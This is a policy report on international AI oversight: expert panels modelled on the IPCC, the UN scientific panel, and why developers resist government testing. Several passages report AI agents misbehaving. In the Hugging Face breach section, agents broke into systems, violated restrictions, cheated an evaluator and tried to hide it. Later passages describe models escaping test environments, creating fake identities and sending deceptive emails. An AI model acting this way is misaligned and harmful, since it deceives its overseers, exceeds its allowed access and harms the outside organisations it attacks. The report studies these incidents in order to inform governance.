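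The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is an organisation of governments that assesses climate research but does none of its own. Its member governments elect a bureau of scientists, which chooses authors from candidates that governments and observer organisations nominate. The authors read the published research, write chapters and state how confident they are in each main finding. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors and approve it by consensus. Since the 1990s, a full assessment has taken six years or more.

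That pace would be too slow for AI. In July 2026, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters, the UN's panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, task complexity would double between ten and 18 times during a six-year assessment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) noted that a draft of the UN resolution asked for "timely and adaptive outputs", which set the planned panel apart from most scientific panels, whose subjects change slowly.

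Even an annual report goes out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, used evidence that had appeared before December 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It found that AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with little human oversight, could reliably complete some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour. By July, the UN panel expected agents "soon" to complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

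AI safety is also a much younger science. Climate researchers have long temperature records and a well-tested physical theory to explain them. AI researchers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and Bengio and colleagues warn that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the abilities they are supposed to. In one study they describe, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models, so a panel that summarised those scores would have missed the problem.

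A scientific panel can still be useful where the science is weak, if it explains what researchers do not know. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, suggests that agreement on what remains unknown could itself be progress, because without it, officials who fear doing too much or too little have few options. The UN panel therefore has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report*, 2026).

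Government approval is slow, and a government that dislikes a sentence in a summary can press for a weaker one. But a government that has approved a summary will find it harder to reject the findings later. The German research institute SWP (2025) argues that for the IPCC, perceived legitimacy matters as much as fidelity to the research. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), a study of how to design a similar body for drug-resistant infections, recommends that those who must act on a panel's findings help to produce them. The IPAIS proposal called for "independence from political interference" instead. The proposed panel could have worked faster and written more freely than the IPCC, but governments could also have ignored it more easily.

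The comparison is weakest on access to evidence. The IPCC and similar bodies mostly use public and academic research. AI developers keep much of the evidence to themselves, and most outsiders cannot afford to check it by repeating the work. According to Bengio and colleagues, the cost of developing the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

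In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) and Oxford's AI governance initiative brought together experts who concluded that no single institution could meet all these demands. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes the work more scientifically rigorous but excludes the newest information, which companies hold. Political support depends on including many countries and groups, which makes the work slower and less focused.

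Some critics rejected the model altogether. Soon after the summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* called an IPCC for AI "a bad idea". The institute, an American free-market think tank, also has a low opinion of the IPCC itself and described its assessments as "supposedly authoritative".

### Independent of companies, yet trusted by them

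Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to be free of commercial bias. They also wanted companies to trust it with information "at a high level of detail", which conflicts with the first aim when the information would embarrass the companies.

Suppose a developer told the panel in confidence that an unreleased model had failed an important safety test. If the panel published this, that developer and other companies might tell it less next time. If it published only a general warning, other scientists could not check the evidence. If it kept quiet, governments would learn nothing. The panel would always have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because they could stop cooperating whenever they liked.

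Regulators in other industries routinely obtain trade secrets with little bargaining because the law obliges companies to submit them. The proposal ruled out giving the panel that kind of authority. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted body would lead people to expect openness from companies before any law required it. If companies refused full access, the panel would collect whatever was public. This would protect its independence, but it would lose the non-public information that made the companies' cooperation valuable.

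METR, a non-profit evaluator, accepted restrictive terms when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made small changes to the wording after hearing from Anthropic, but not to their conclusions. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and expect different terms in future.

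Anthropic's restraint is a reason to trust this review. But a veto makes such reviews harder to interpret as a group, because the public might never hear of one that a company had blocked. A public panel could ask for better terms. For example, it could let companies remove defined kinds of secrets, such as instructions for an attack, but not conclusions, and it could state how much they had removed. Companies might refuse, and a panel without legal powers could not compel them.

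The choice of experts raises the same difficulty, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for developers or used to. The proposal was to pool knowledge from the private sector, universities, governments and civil society, but it did not explain how to keep members with commercial ties from influencing the findings.

### The International AI Safety Report

Rishi Sunak took up the idea before Carnegie had published its version. On 26 October 2023 he announced that he would propose "a truly global expert panel", inspired by the IPCC and nominated by the summit's participants (the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023)). A week later, he told the summit's closing press conference that every country had agreed to nominate experts.

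The governments had agreed to support something smaller than a standing panel. According to the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a single report, with a group of academics to help him and experts from participating countries to advise him. The report would summarise existing research on frontier AI, without producing new material or recommending policies, and Britain would provide the secretariat.

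That report became a series. An interim version came out shortly before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers also publish shorter updates between editions. They released the second update in November 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Specialists commented on early drafts, and a combined draft then went to senior researchers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Eighteen companies took part in the review, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. Reviewers could suggest changes, but the writers had full discretion over the text, so no government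 or company could block a finding, which is a large departure from the IPCC.

The report's scope has moved closer to the IPAIS proposal. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition concentrates on what Bengio and colleagues call emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, and leaves broader concerns to others, such as the UN panel.

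The report does not have the independent institutional base that the proposal called for. Britain commissioned it, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. The UK institute tests unreleased models, but the report's writers use published evidence. American support also looks weaker than in 2023. The United States backed the report at Bletchley but is not listed among the countries with nominees on the 2026 advisory panel, which include China.

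### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations started later and has set up a more permanent body. In 2024 its members agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that included a scientific panel on AI. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). No country asked for a vote, according to the Assembly's records.

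The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals and do not represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest as nominees and throughout their terms. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except in military matters. They write one report a year and as many shorter thematic briefs as they think necessary. These should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may inform decisions but not recommend them. The resolution gives the panel no power to obtain information from companies.

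UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, Inquirer Plus reported, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them. Members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Their co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Bengio, who therefore leads both bodies. Sharing a leader makes it easier for the two bodies to avoid duplication, but also makes their assessments less independent of each other than they look.

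At the United States' demand, the General Assembly held a vote on appointing the members in February 2026. It approved them 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the Americans and with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United States also objected to what it considered an opaque selection process, and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel has no such authority and cannot even recommend a policy. But American opposition matters because most of the leading developers are American, and their government could have encouraged them to cooperate with the panel.

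Other governments worried about the panel's independence. Ukraine abstained because of a Russian member who, it said, had close ties to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree on rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them.

Funding is another weak point. The resolution provides for staff support from existing UN resources and encourages voluntary contributions, including from companies. Donors must be named publicly, so outsiders could at least see whether a developer was helping to pay for the panel. The IPAIS proposal called for a stable funding base, which voluntary contributions cannot guarantee.

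The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April and published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members' terms began. The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's growing capabilities. The report covers seven areas, including economics, education, human rights and child safety as well as security. This breadth would not have fit the IPAIS proposal's narrow focus, but it probably helped win support from developing countries, many of which want a larger part in decisions about AI and help building their own capacity.

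| | IPAIS, as proposed | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Find facts and assess evidence; no power to regulate or make policy | Summarise existing research; no policy recommendations | Assess existing research; may inform policy but not prescribe it |
| Appointment | Experts from around the world; method left open | Britain commissioned the chair; countries and international organisations nominate advisers | The secretary-general recommends 40 members from an open call; the General Assembly appoints them |
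| Scope | Safety and security | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military |
| Role of companies | Share detailed information and contribute expertise | Comment on drafts | Their staff may be members, with conflicts disclosed; companies may donate |
| Access to unpublished evidence | Hoped for, but voluntary | No right of access | No right of access |
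| Frequency | "Regularly", with no interval given | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with briefs when needed |

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

On 21 September the UN panel published its first thematic brief, on the July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. It released the brief unedited, in time for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York, and planned to update it later. No UN body had to approve the text, so the panel could publish within about two months of the breach.

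The panel confirmed that the agents had violated OpenAI's restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that no person had directed the individual steps. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to a loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred in a real system, not just in a laboratory.

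The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People did stop the agents, but the panel found that this did not guarantee they could stop more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, or when one might happen. It described the methods that aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity use to deal with dangerous failures, but recommended none of them.

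The brief was useful to governments that had seen two companies' statements and a lot of alarming press coverage. It gave them a common account of the incident, placed it in the context of other research, and marked the uncertainties. For a country with no AI testing institute of its own, it may have been the most authoritative source available.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws its facts from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research. Hugging Face could describe what had happened to its own systems, but the agents had been running at OpenAI, so anyone studying their reasoning needed OpenAI's records. METR did its own analysis, but its evidence could not be entirely independent of the company. The US Senate also heard from METR nine days later, when its president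 testified about the incident to a subcommittee. He told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

An outside panel can also miss important evidence that companies have not published. In its preliminary report of 1 July, the UN panel warned that nobody could guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was growing. By then OpenAI had some of the best evidence available. On 26 August, the company disclosed that it had seen its models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The UN panel could not report on this until OpenAI chose to publish it. A panel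 that received confidential warnings from companies might have learned of it in time to include it in its report, and might have asked why the test was still running.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the panel asked the wrong question. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and failed to enforce the rules, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. They argue that by blaming misaligned models, the panel shifted responsibility from the company to its software and favoured technical remedies over legal liability. The panel's brief does discuss liability, but focuses on the difficulty of proving what caused a loss, deciding what counts as reasonable care and covering losses too large for one company.

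The panel acknowledged the company's part. Its press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident, and the brief describes the agents' behaviour as a result of "deliberate corporate choices" about training and testing. Both explanations can be true, since a company can train agents badly and also fail to contain them. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the emphasis affects what governments do next. Governments may fund research if they think the main problem is training, or pass stricter laws or take companies to court if they think it is corporate negligence.

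A panel that relies on voluntary disclosure can also study the agents more easily than it can study the company. To judge whether OpenAI was negligent, the panel would need to know who saw the warning signs in May, what they told their managers and why the evaluation went on. Companies rarely volunteer such evidence, but a court can order them to produce it, as may happen in California's lawsuit over the incident.

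Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel interpreted what the agents wrote. At one point the brief suggests that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward to benefit the group. The critics reply that a language model's text reflects its training data and its situation, and does not reveal human-like intentions. The panel had explained that it used words such as "goal" and "try" only as shorthand for observable behaviour, but "willingly" is hard to read that way.

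For a government that wants to prevent another breach, the agents' actions matter more than their intentions. Still, researchers could learn more about the causes by rerunning the same models under controlled conditions, as Britain's institute did after the Mythos 5 incident. The UN panel has neither the models nor a mandate for new experiments, so it must wait for others to run them and publish the results.

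The brief also points out that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. An international panel could compare incidents from many companies, but only if someone reported them to the panel. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. It could then ask governments to share confidential incident reports, although the United States, which would have the most to share, opposes even the present mandate.

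## Why do developers hold back from governments?

Most leading developers ask officials for meetings, help write codes of practice and hand over at least some of their models for testing. They resist when a government wants to make cooperation a legal duty, or when cooperating could expose their secrets, take up their time or lead to a lawsuit. Companies have given some of these reasons themselves. Others are critics' guesses or are inferred only from what companies have done.

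### Dialogue and lobbying

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the US Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on documents showing that the company had tried to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In a white paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that strict rules should apply to companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, not to those that build general-purpose systems. Microsoft and Google had already made the same argument, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*.

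The draft that EU legislators approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. It placed lighter requirements on the developers of powerful "foundation models", a category that OpenAI had encouraged. Digital Watch concluded that the lobbying had succeeded, but OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate because several companies made the same case. According to the International Business Times, OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its comments. OpenAI had also shown officials ChatGPT's safety features in March 2023.

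OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since a company can support licences for a few very powerful systems and still object to strict rules for all general-purpose ones. But Altman recommended a law that Congress had not begun to write, while the white paper dealt with one that European legislators were already drafting.

The lobbying continued around the time of the Bletchley summit. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reported in *Byte by byte* (2023) that large technology companies used privileged access to senior policymakers to argue for weaker rules on foundation models. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all travelled to Europe to meet commissioners and heads of state, according to the group's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). The group blames this lobbying for France, Germany and Italy's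 decision to oppose rules on how companies develop such models. France also had its own developer, Mistral AI, to consider.

The final Act left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Developers were keen to help write it. OpenAI and Google applied to join the working groups, and Amazon hoped to "contribute our expertise", according to The News International's *Tech giants push to dilute Europe’s AI Act*. Euronews (2025) reported that the European Commission had appointed 13 experts to draft the code and let about 1,000 participants comment.

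Developers also met the experts who chaired the working groups in separate workshops that some 350 other organisations could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, based on interviews and confidential lobbying papers, describes what the companies wanted. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk for companies to consider. The third draft largely included this change. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers.

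The whole technology industry spends €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. That total includes lobbying on competition law and many other topics besides AI, so it is only a rough guide to how much developers spend opposing AI rules.

In August 2024, OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement to let the federal AI Safety Institute test its models, but opposed a California bill that would have imposed legal duties. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks.

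Developers disagreed about the bill. Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of penalties for companies whose models had not yet harmed anyone. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the revised bill probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

What companies tell a government also depends on what it wants to hear. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plans. Before the companies replied, Vice President Vance warned against "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found the word "safety" once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions, which both ran to more than a dozen pages, and nowhere in Meta's. Meyer (2025) reports in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that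 OpenAI cited competition from China as a reason to shield it from state AI bills and copyright rules.

### Trade secrets

Companies openly say they worry about their secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief lists "competitive disadvantage" among the fears that discourage companies from sharing information.

The negotiations in Brussels suggest that developers are especially protective of their training data. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation, but had resisted the copyright rules far more. Those rules would have required companies to check whether they could lawfully use their training material. OpenAI had already been criticized for refusing to answer questions about its training data. Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation thought companies were "going out of their way to avoid transparency".

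A list of training data could help both competitors and authors who want to sue, so a company that calls its data a trade secret may be keeping it private for both reasons. Google and Microsoft raised the legal concern when they objected that the draft code would "reverse the burden of proof" in copyright law.

Critics have also cited trade secrets to explain why Meta held back. Mickle, Tan and Frenkel's *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* reported that in June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to let the government review its models. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) suggested that a company spending so much on AI had reason to keep its newest designs secret. It added that a recent breach had put some of Meta's training secrets at risk. Meta did not give this explanation. Its spokesperson,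 Francis Brennan, said only that the company was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon.

Fear of exposing trade secrets cannot fully explain Meta's delay, because five competitors with equally valuable secrets had already signed. That fear better explains why developers are reluctant to let testers inspect a model's internal workings.

### Delay to a release

A developer earns nothing from a new model while it waits for a government review, and a competitor may release first. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government wanted to approve access customer by customer.

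OpenAI complied and on 26 June released the model only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and promised to make the model generally available as fast as possible. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique by the liberal American think tank Center for American Progress, is the source for both statements. It also cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, so OpenAI waited at least 12 days.

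The White House framework of August 2026 could cause longer delays. It lets the government review a model for up to 30 days, and officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers then see nearly the same version the public will get, but the review comes when waiting costs the company most.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's own staff may also have limited access to the model during the review. If staff use their newest model to write code and develop the next one, a month without it could slow the company's research as well as its sales. But limited access would also help address the internal use that governments find hard to oversee.

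Cooperation does not guarantee a smooth release either. Anthropic had given the government Fable 5 to review, but in June it still got less than 90 minutes' notice to withdraw the model. If reviewed models can still be withdrawn suddenly, developers have less reason to accept the delay that review causes.

### Repeated tests in many countries

In 2024, when Britain's institute was trying to get early access to models, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

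Each additional test takes staff time and may find little that an earlier one missed. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have all set up institutes, and warns that companies could face overlapping tests with conflicting standards. Governments can also interfere with each other's testing. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until American systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)).

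But Clegg's argument does not explain Meta's own record very well. If the problem was too many testers, Meta could have reached an agreement with the American institute. Two years later, it was the only major American developer that had not done so. The British and American institutes had also agreed to test models jointly, which would have spared Meta some duplication. Meta did accept the White House framework in August 2026, along with the other companies at the meeting where officials presented it.

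OpenAI made a similar argument within the United States when it said Congress, rather than California, should regulate frontier AI. A single national law would be simpler than 50 state laws, but until Congress passes one, a company that opposes state laws is left with no binding rules.

### Liability and disclosure

Submitting a model to government testers could expose a developer to legal risk. Suppose the testers tell a company that its new model can help someone attack a power grid, and the company releases it with only a partial fix. If an attack follows, their report could be evidence that the company knew of the danger, whereas a company that never submitted the model might have no such document. But a record of cooperation could also help in court by showing that the company had taken care.

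The Frontier Model Forum cites legal liability and regulatory penalties as reasons companies share less. It also worries that deadlines for reporting incidents may lead companies to give the authorities a wrong account because they haven't yet found the cause. The Forum's director, Meserole, asked Congress to clarify when agencies might have to publish what companies tell them voluntarily. Neither he nor the Forum named a company that had withheld a model for this reason.

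Developers cannot be sure that what they tell officials will stay private. Governments have so far kept much of the information about testing secret, including the more sensitive results of Britain's AI Safety Institute. The White House has refused to give key documents about its testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that sued under freedom-of-information law, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Although that dispute is about the government's rules rather than a company's secrets, it shows that outsiders will go to court for information about testing.

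### Doubts about officials

There is less evidence that developers think officials are incompetent. The clearest statement came from Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, who wrote with Eric Schmidt in 2023 that politicians lacked a basic understanding of AI. They were arguing that governments needed a scientific panel, not that companies should withhold models. The complaint was also easier to justify in 2023, when the British department in charge of AI had only one frontier AI researcher.

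Developers have better reason to complain that officials are unpredictable. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Lawfare podcast that companies "would love regulators to tell them" which evaluations they need. Mickle and colleagues reported that, weeks after President Trump's order of June 2026, it was still unclear who would lead the American reviews or what standards models had to meet. After the White House finished its framework, a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials still had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that determine which models the framework covers.

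Developers might also doubt whether government testers can control the models they receive. Britain's institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July 2026. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. But government testers were not alone in failing to contain models, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that theirs had broken into other companies' systems during safety testing.

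### An illustrative example

Developers may withhold their models even when all of them would gain from testing. The numbers in this example are invented.

Two developers each decide whether to submit a new model to a government tester. Each submission gives both firms a benefit *b*, because both can fix the flaws the tester finds, and an accident at either firm would damage trust in both. Submitting costs the submitter *c* in staff time and fees. If only one firm submits, it also loses *r* to its rival, because some customers choose the model that comes out sooner.

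Let *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *r* = 3. If both firms submit, each receives two benefits and bears one cost, for a payoff of 2*b* − *c* = 3. If only one submits, it gets *b* − *c* − *r* = −2, while its rival gets *b* + *r* = 5. If neither submits, both get 0.

Whatever its rival does, a firm does better by withholding. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival submits, and 0 instead of −2 if the rival withholds. Both firms therefore withhold and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had submitted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

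A firm does better by submitting exactly when *b* − *c* > *r*, whatever its rival does. If the rival submits, the firm gets 2*b* − *c* by submitting and *b* + *r* by withholding. If the rival withholds, the firm gets *b* − *c* − *r* by submitting and 0 by withholding.

| Situation | Each firm's result if both submit | If only one submits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large competitive loss (*r* = 3, *c* = 1) | 3 | Submitter −2, rival 5 | Both withhold and get 0 |
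| Small competitive loss (*r* = 0.5, *c* = 1) | 3 | Submitter 0.5, rival 2.5 | Both submit and get 3 |
| Small loss, but a second country repeats the test (*r* = 0.5, *c* = 2) | 2 | Submitter −0.5, rival 2.5 | Both withhold and get 0 |
| The law requires both to submit (*c* = 1) | 3 | Cannot happen | Both submit and get 3 |

With a small competitive loss, *b* − *c* is 1, which is more than 0.5, so both firms submit. If a second country adds a test that finds nothing new, the cost doubles and *b* − *c* falls to 0, so both withhold again. They would still be better off if both submitted, since each would get 2.

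If the law requires both firms to test, *r* disappears, because neither can gain customers by skipping the test. But repeated tests still have a cost. If each additional country adds 1 to that cost and finds nothing new, the firms break even when four countries require testing and lose when a fifth does. Clegg's complaint would therefore still matter if testing were compulsory.

### What the example leaves out

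Five American developers signed testing agreements though no law required it. If developers faced only the losses and benefits in the first row of the table, none would submit a model. So for these five, either the competitive loss was small or the example leaves out something that made submitting worthwhile.

A developer that submits a model for testing may get useful feedback that its rival does not. CEPA points out that government institutes have national security information that developers lack. It also quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic describing outside testing as "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", though in 2024 he had called pre-release testing very difficult to implement.

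The value of this feedback depends on the test. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed dozens of people in the field and found that commercial incentives lead large companies to favour tests of performance and of problems that could embarrass them. Tests for wider harm to society may be less useful to the company that pays for them.

A good reputation can bring in customers, and a government can buy the products of companies that cooperate. With *r* = 3, a contract worth more than 2, open only to a firm that submits its model, would make submitting the better choice. Companies may also fear what a government will do if they refuse. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind when it accepted the limits on GPT-5.6, though OpenAI did not say so.

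Developers face this choice again with every new model. Suppose each firm submits as long as its rival does, but stops for good if the rival ever withholds. With *r* = 3, a firm that breaks the arrangement gets 5 instead of 3 once, then 0 instead of 3 in every later round. It does better to keep submitting if it values each future round at least 40% as much as the one before. However, the arrangement works only if each firm can tell whether the other submitted, and governments often do not reveal which models they have tested.

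### One absent developer

A developer that stays out can benefit from the others' tests without paying for its own. In the example, a firm that submits while its rival never does gets −2 if the competitive loss is large, so it will soon stop. If the loss is small, it gets 0.5 and has reason to continue, though it would get 3 if its rival took part. A developer's absence therefore does the most damage when the others were taking part only because they expected everyone to.

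When one developer doesn't take part, the others' work is also less useful to the public. If five companies block their models from helping with a cyberattack, an attacker can look for a sixth that hasn't. According to Nolan, the White House framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that are close behind the leading American models. Developers covered by the framework can therefore argue that review delays them while these competitors face none.

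A company can weaken joint rules by threatening to stay out. While experts were drafting the EU code, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on whether it would take part. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the developers did not sign, so the drafters wanted to concede enough to win them over. The third draft only encouraged several steps that the second had required. Google signed the final version in the summer of 2025, but Meta refused.

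## How do governments' own choices help or hinder joint work?

Governments also hold back. In 2026 the US government asked two developers to keep new models from British testers, did not publish its own framework for testing models, and brought its testing centre closer to the White House. But confidential contact between companies and government worked well in one important case. OpenAI and Anthropic told officials that their models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, which gave the government time to prepare a warning.

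### The request to keep models from Britain

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

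The Deccan Chronicle reported that the US government wanted American systems to be secure before it shared the models with partners. A new model may be able to find flaws in software that banks, power companies and government departments use. If American defenders get the model first, they can repair those flaws before anyone exploits them. Sharing an unreleased model with more organisations also gives thieves more places to steal it from.

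Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. It said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others at home and abroad. Anthropic declined to comment on the request, so its reasons are not certain, but Politico concluded that it appeared to have agreed. It also had good reason to avoid another dispute with the government, which, Bloomberg reported, had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company will find it hard to treat a government's request as optional when that government has recently used its legal powers against it.

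OpenAI's response is less clear. On 22 September it launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the institute as well. OpenAI declined to comment.

Washington's reason justifies giving American defenders the models early, but it does not fully explain why British testers had to wait. Letting a government institute test a model is very different from selling it to the public. The British and American institutes had agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, and they could have tested these at the same time. Since both countries use much of the same software, British findings might have helped secure American systems. The White House could have made a stronger case by citing the British institute's July tests, during which models attacked real organisations, but the official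 Politico quoted gave a different reason.

### What the interruption cost Britain

Bloomberg describes the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but its money and staff are of little use for this work without models to test. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

Britain lost the chance to look for dangers in Mythos 5.1 before others began using it. Restricting the model to American organisations reduced the risk from British users, but someone in the United States could still misuse it, or use a stolen copy, to attack a British hospital. If the institute had no early access to the three models launched on 22 September, people in Britain may have been able to use them before their government had tested them.

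The immediate loss was probably modest. After the July incident, the institute had restricted its own testing until about 1 October, so even with access to the models, it might not have been able to run all its usual tests in the first week after Politico's report.

The interruption did more lasting damage to the institute's position. British ministers had presented the institute as a permanent public check on the companies' work, but a foreign government was able to suspend part of the institute's work without consulting Parliament or changing any law. Developers also learned that an agreement with the British government might not hold if the US government objected.

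On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing the White House. According to The Straits Times, representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the change "a big win for the UK", but also relied on the Telegraph, so the article does not independently confirm the reversal.

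Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The policy probably lasted longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico published its story, and the American official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The British government concluded from the episode that it needed more than goodwill. Butcher reports that it was preparing to push for tougher security around AI and to call for international regulation.

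### A testing framework that few people have read

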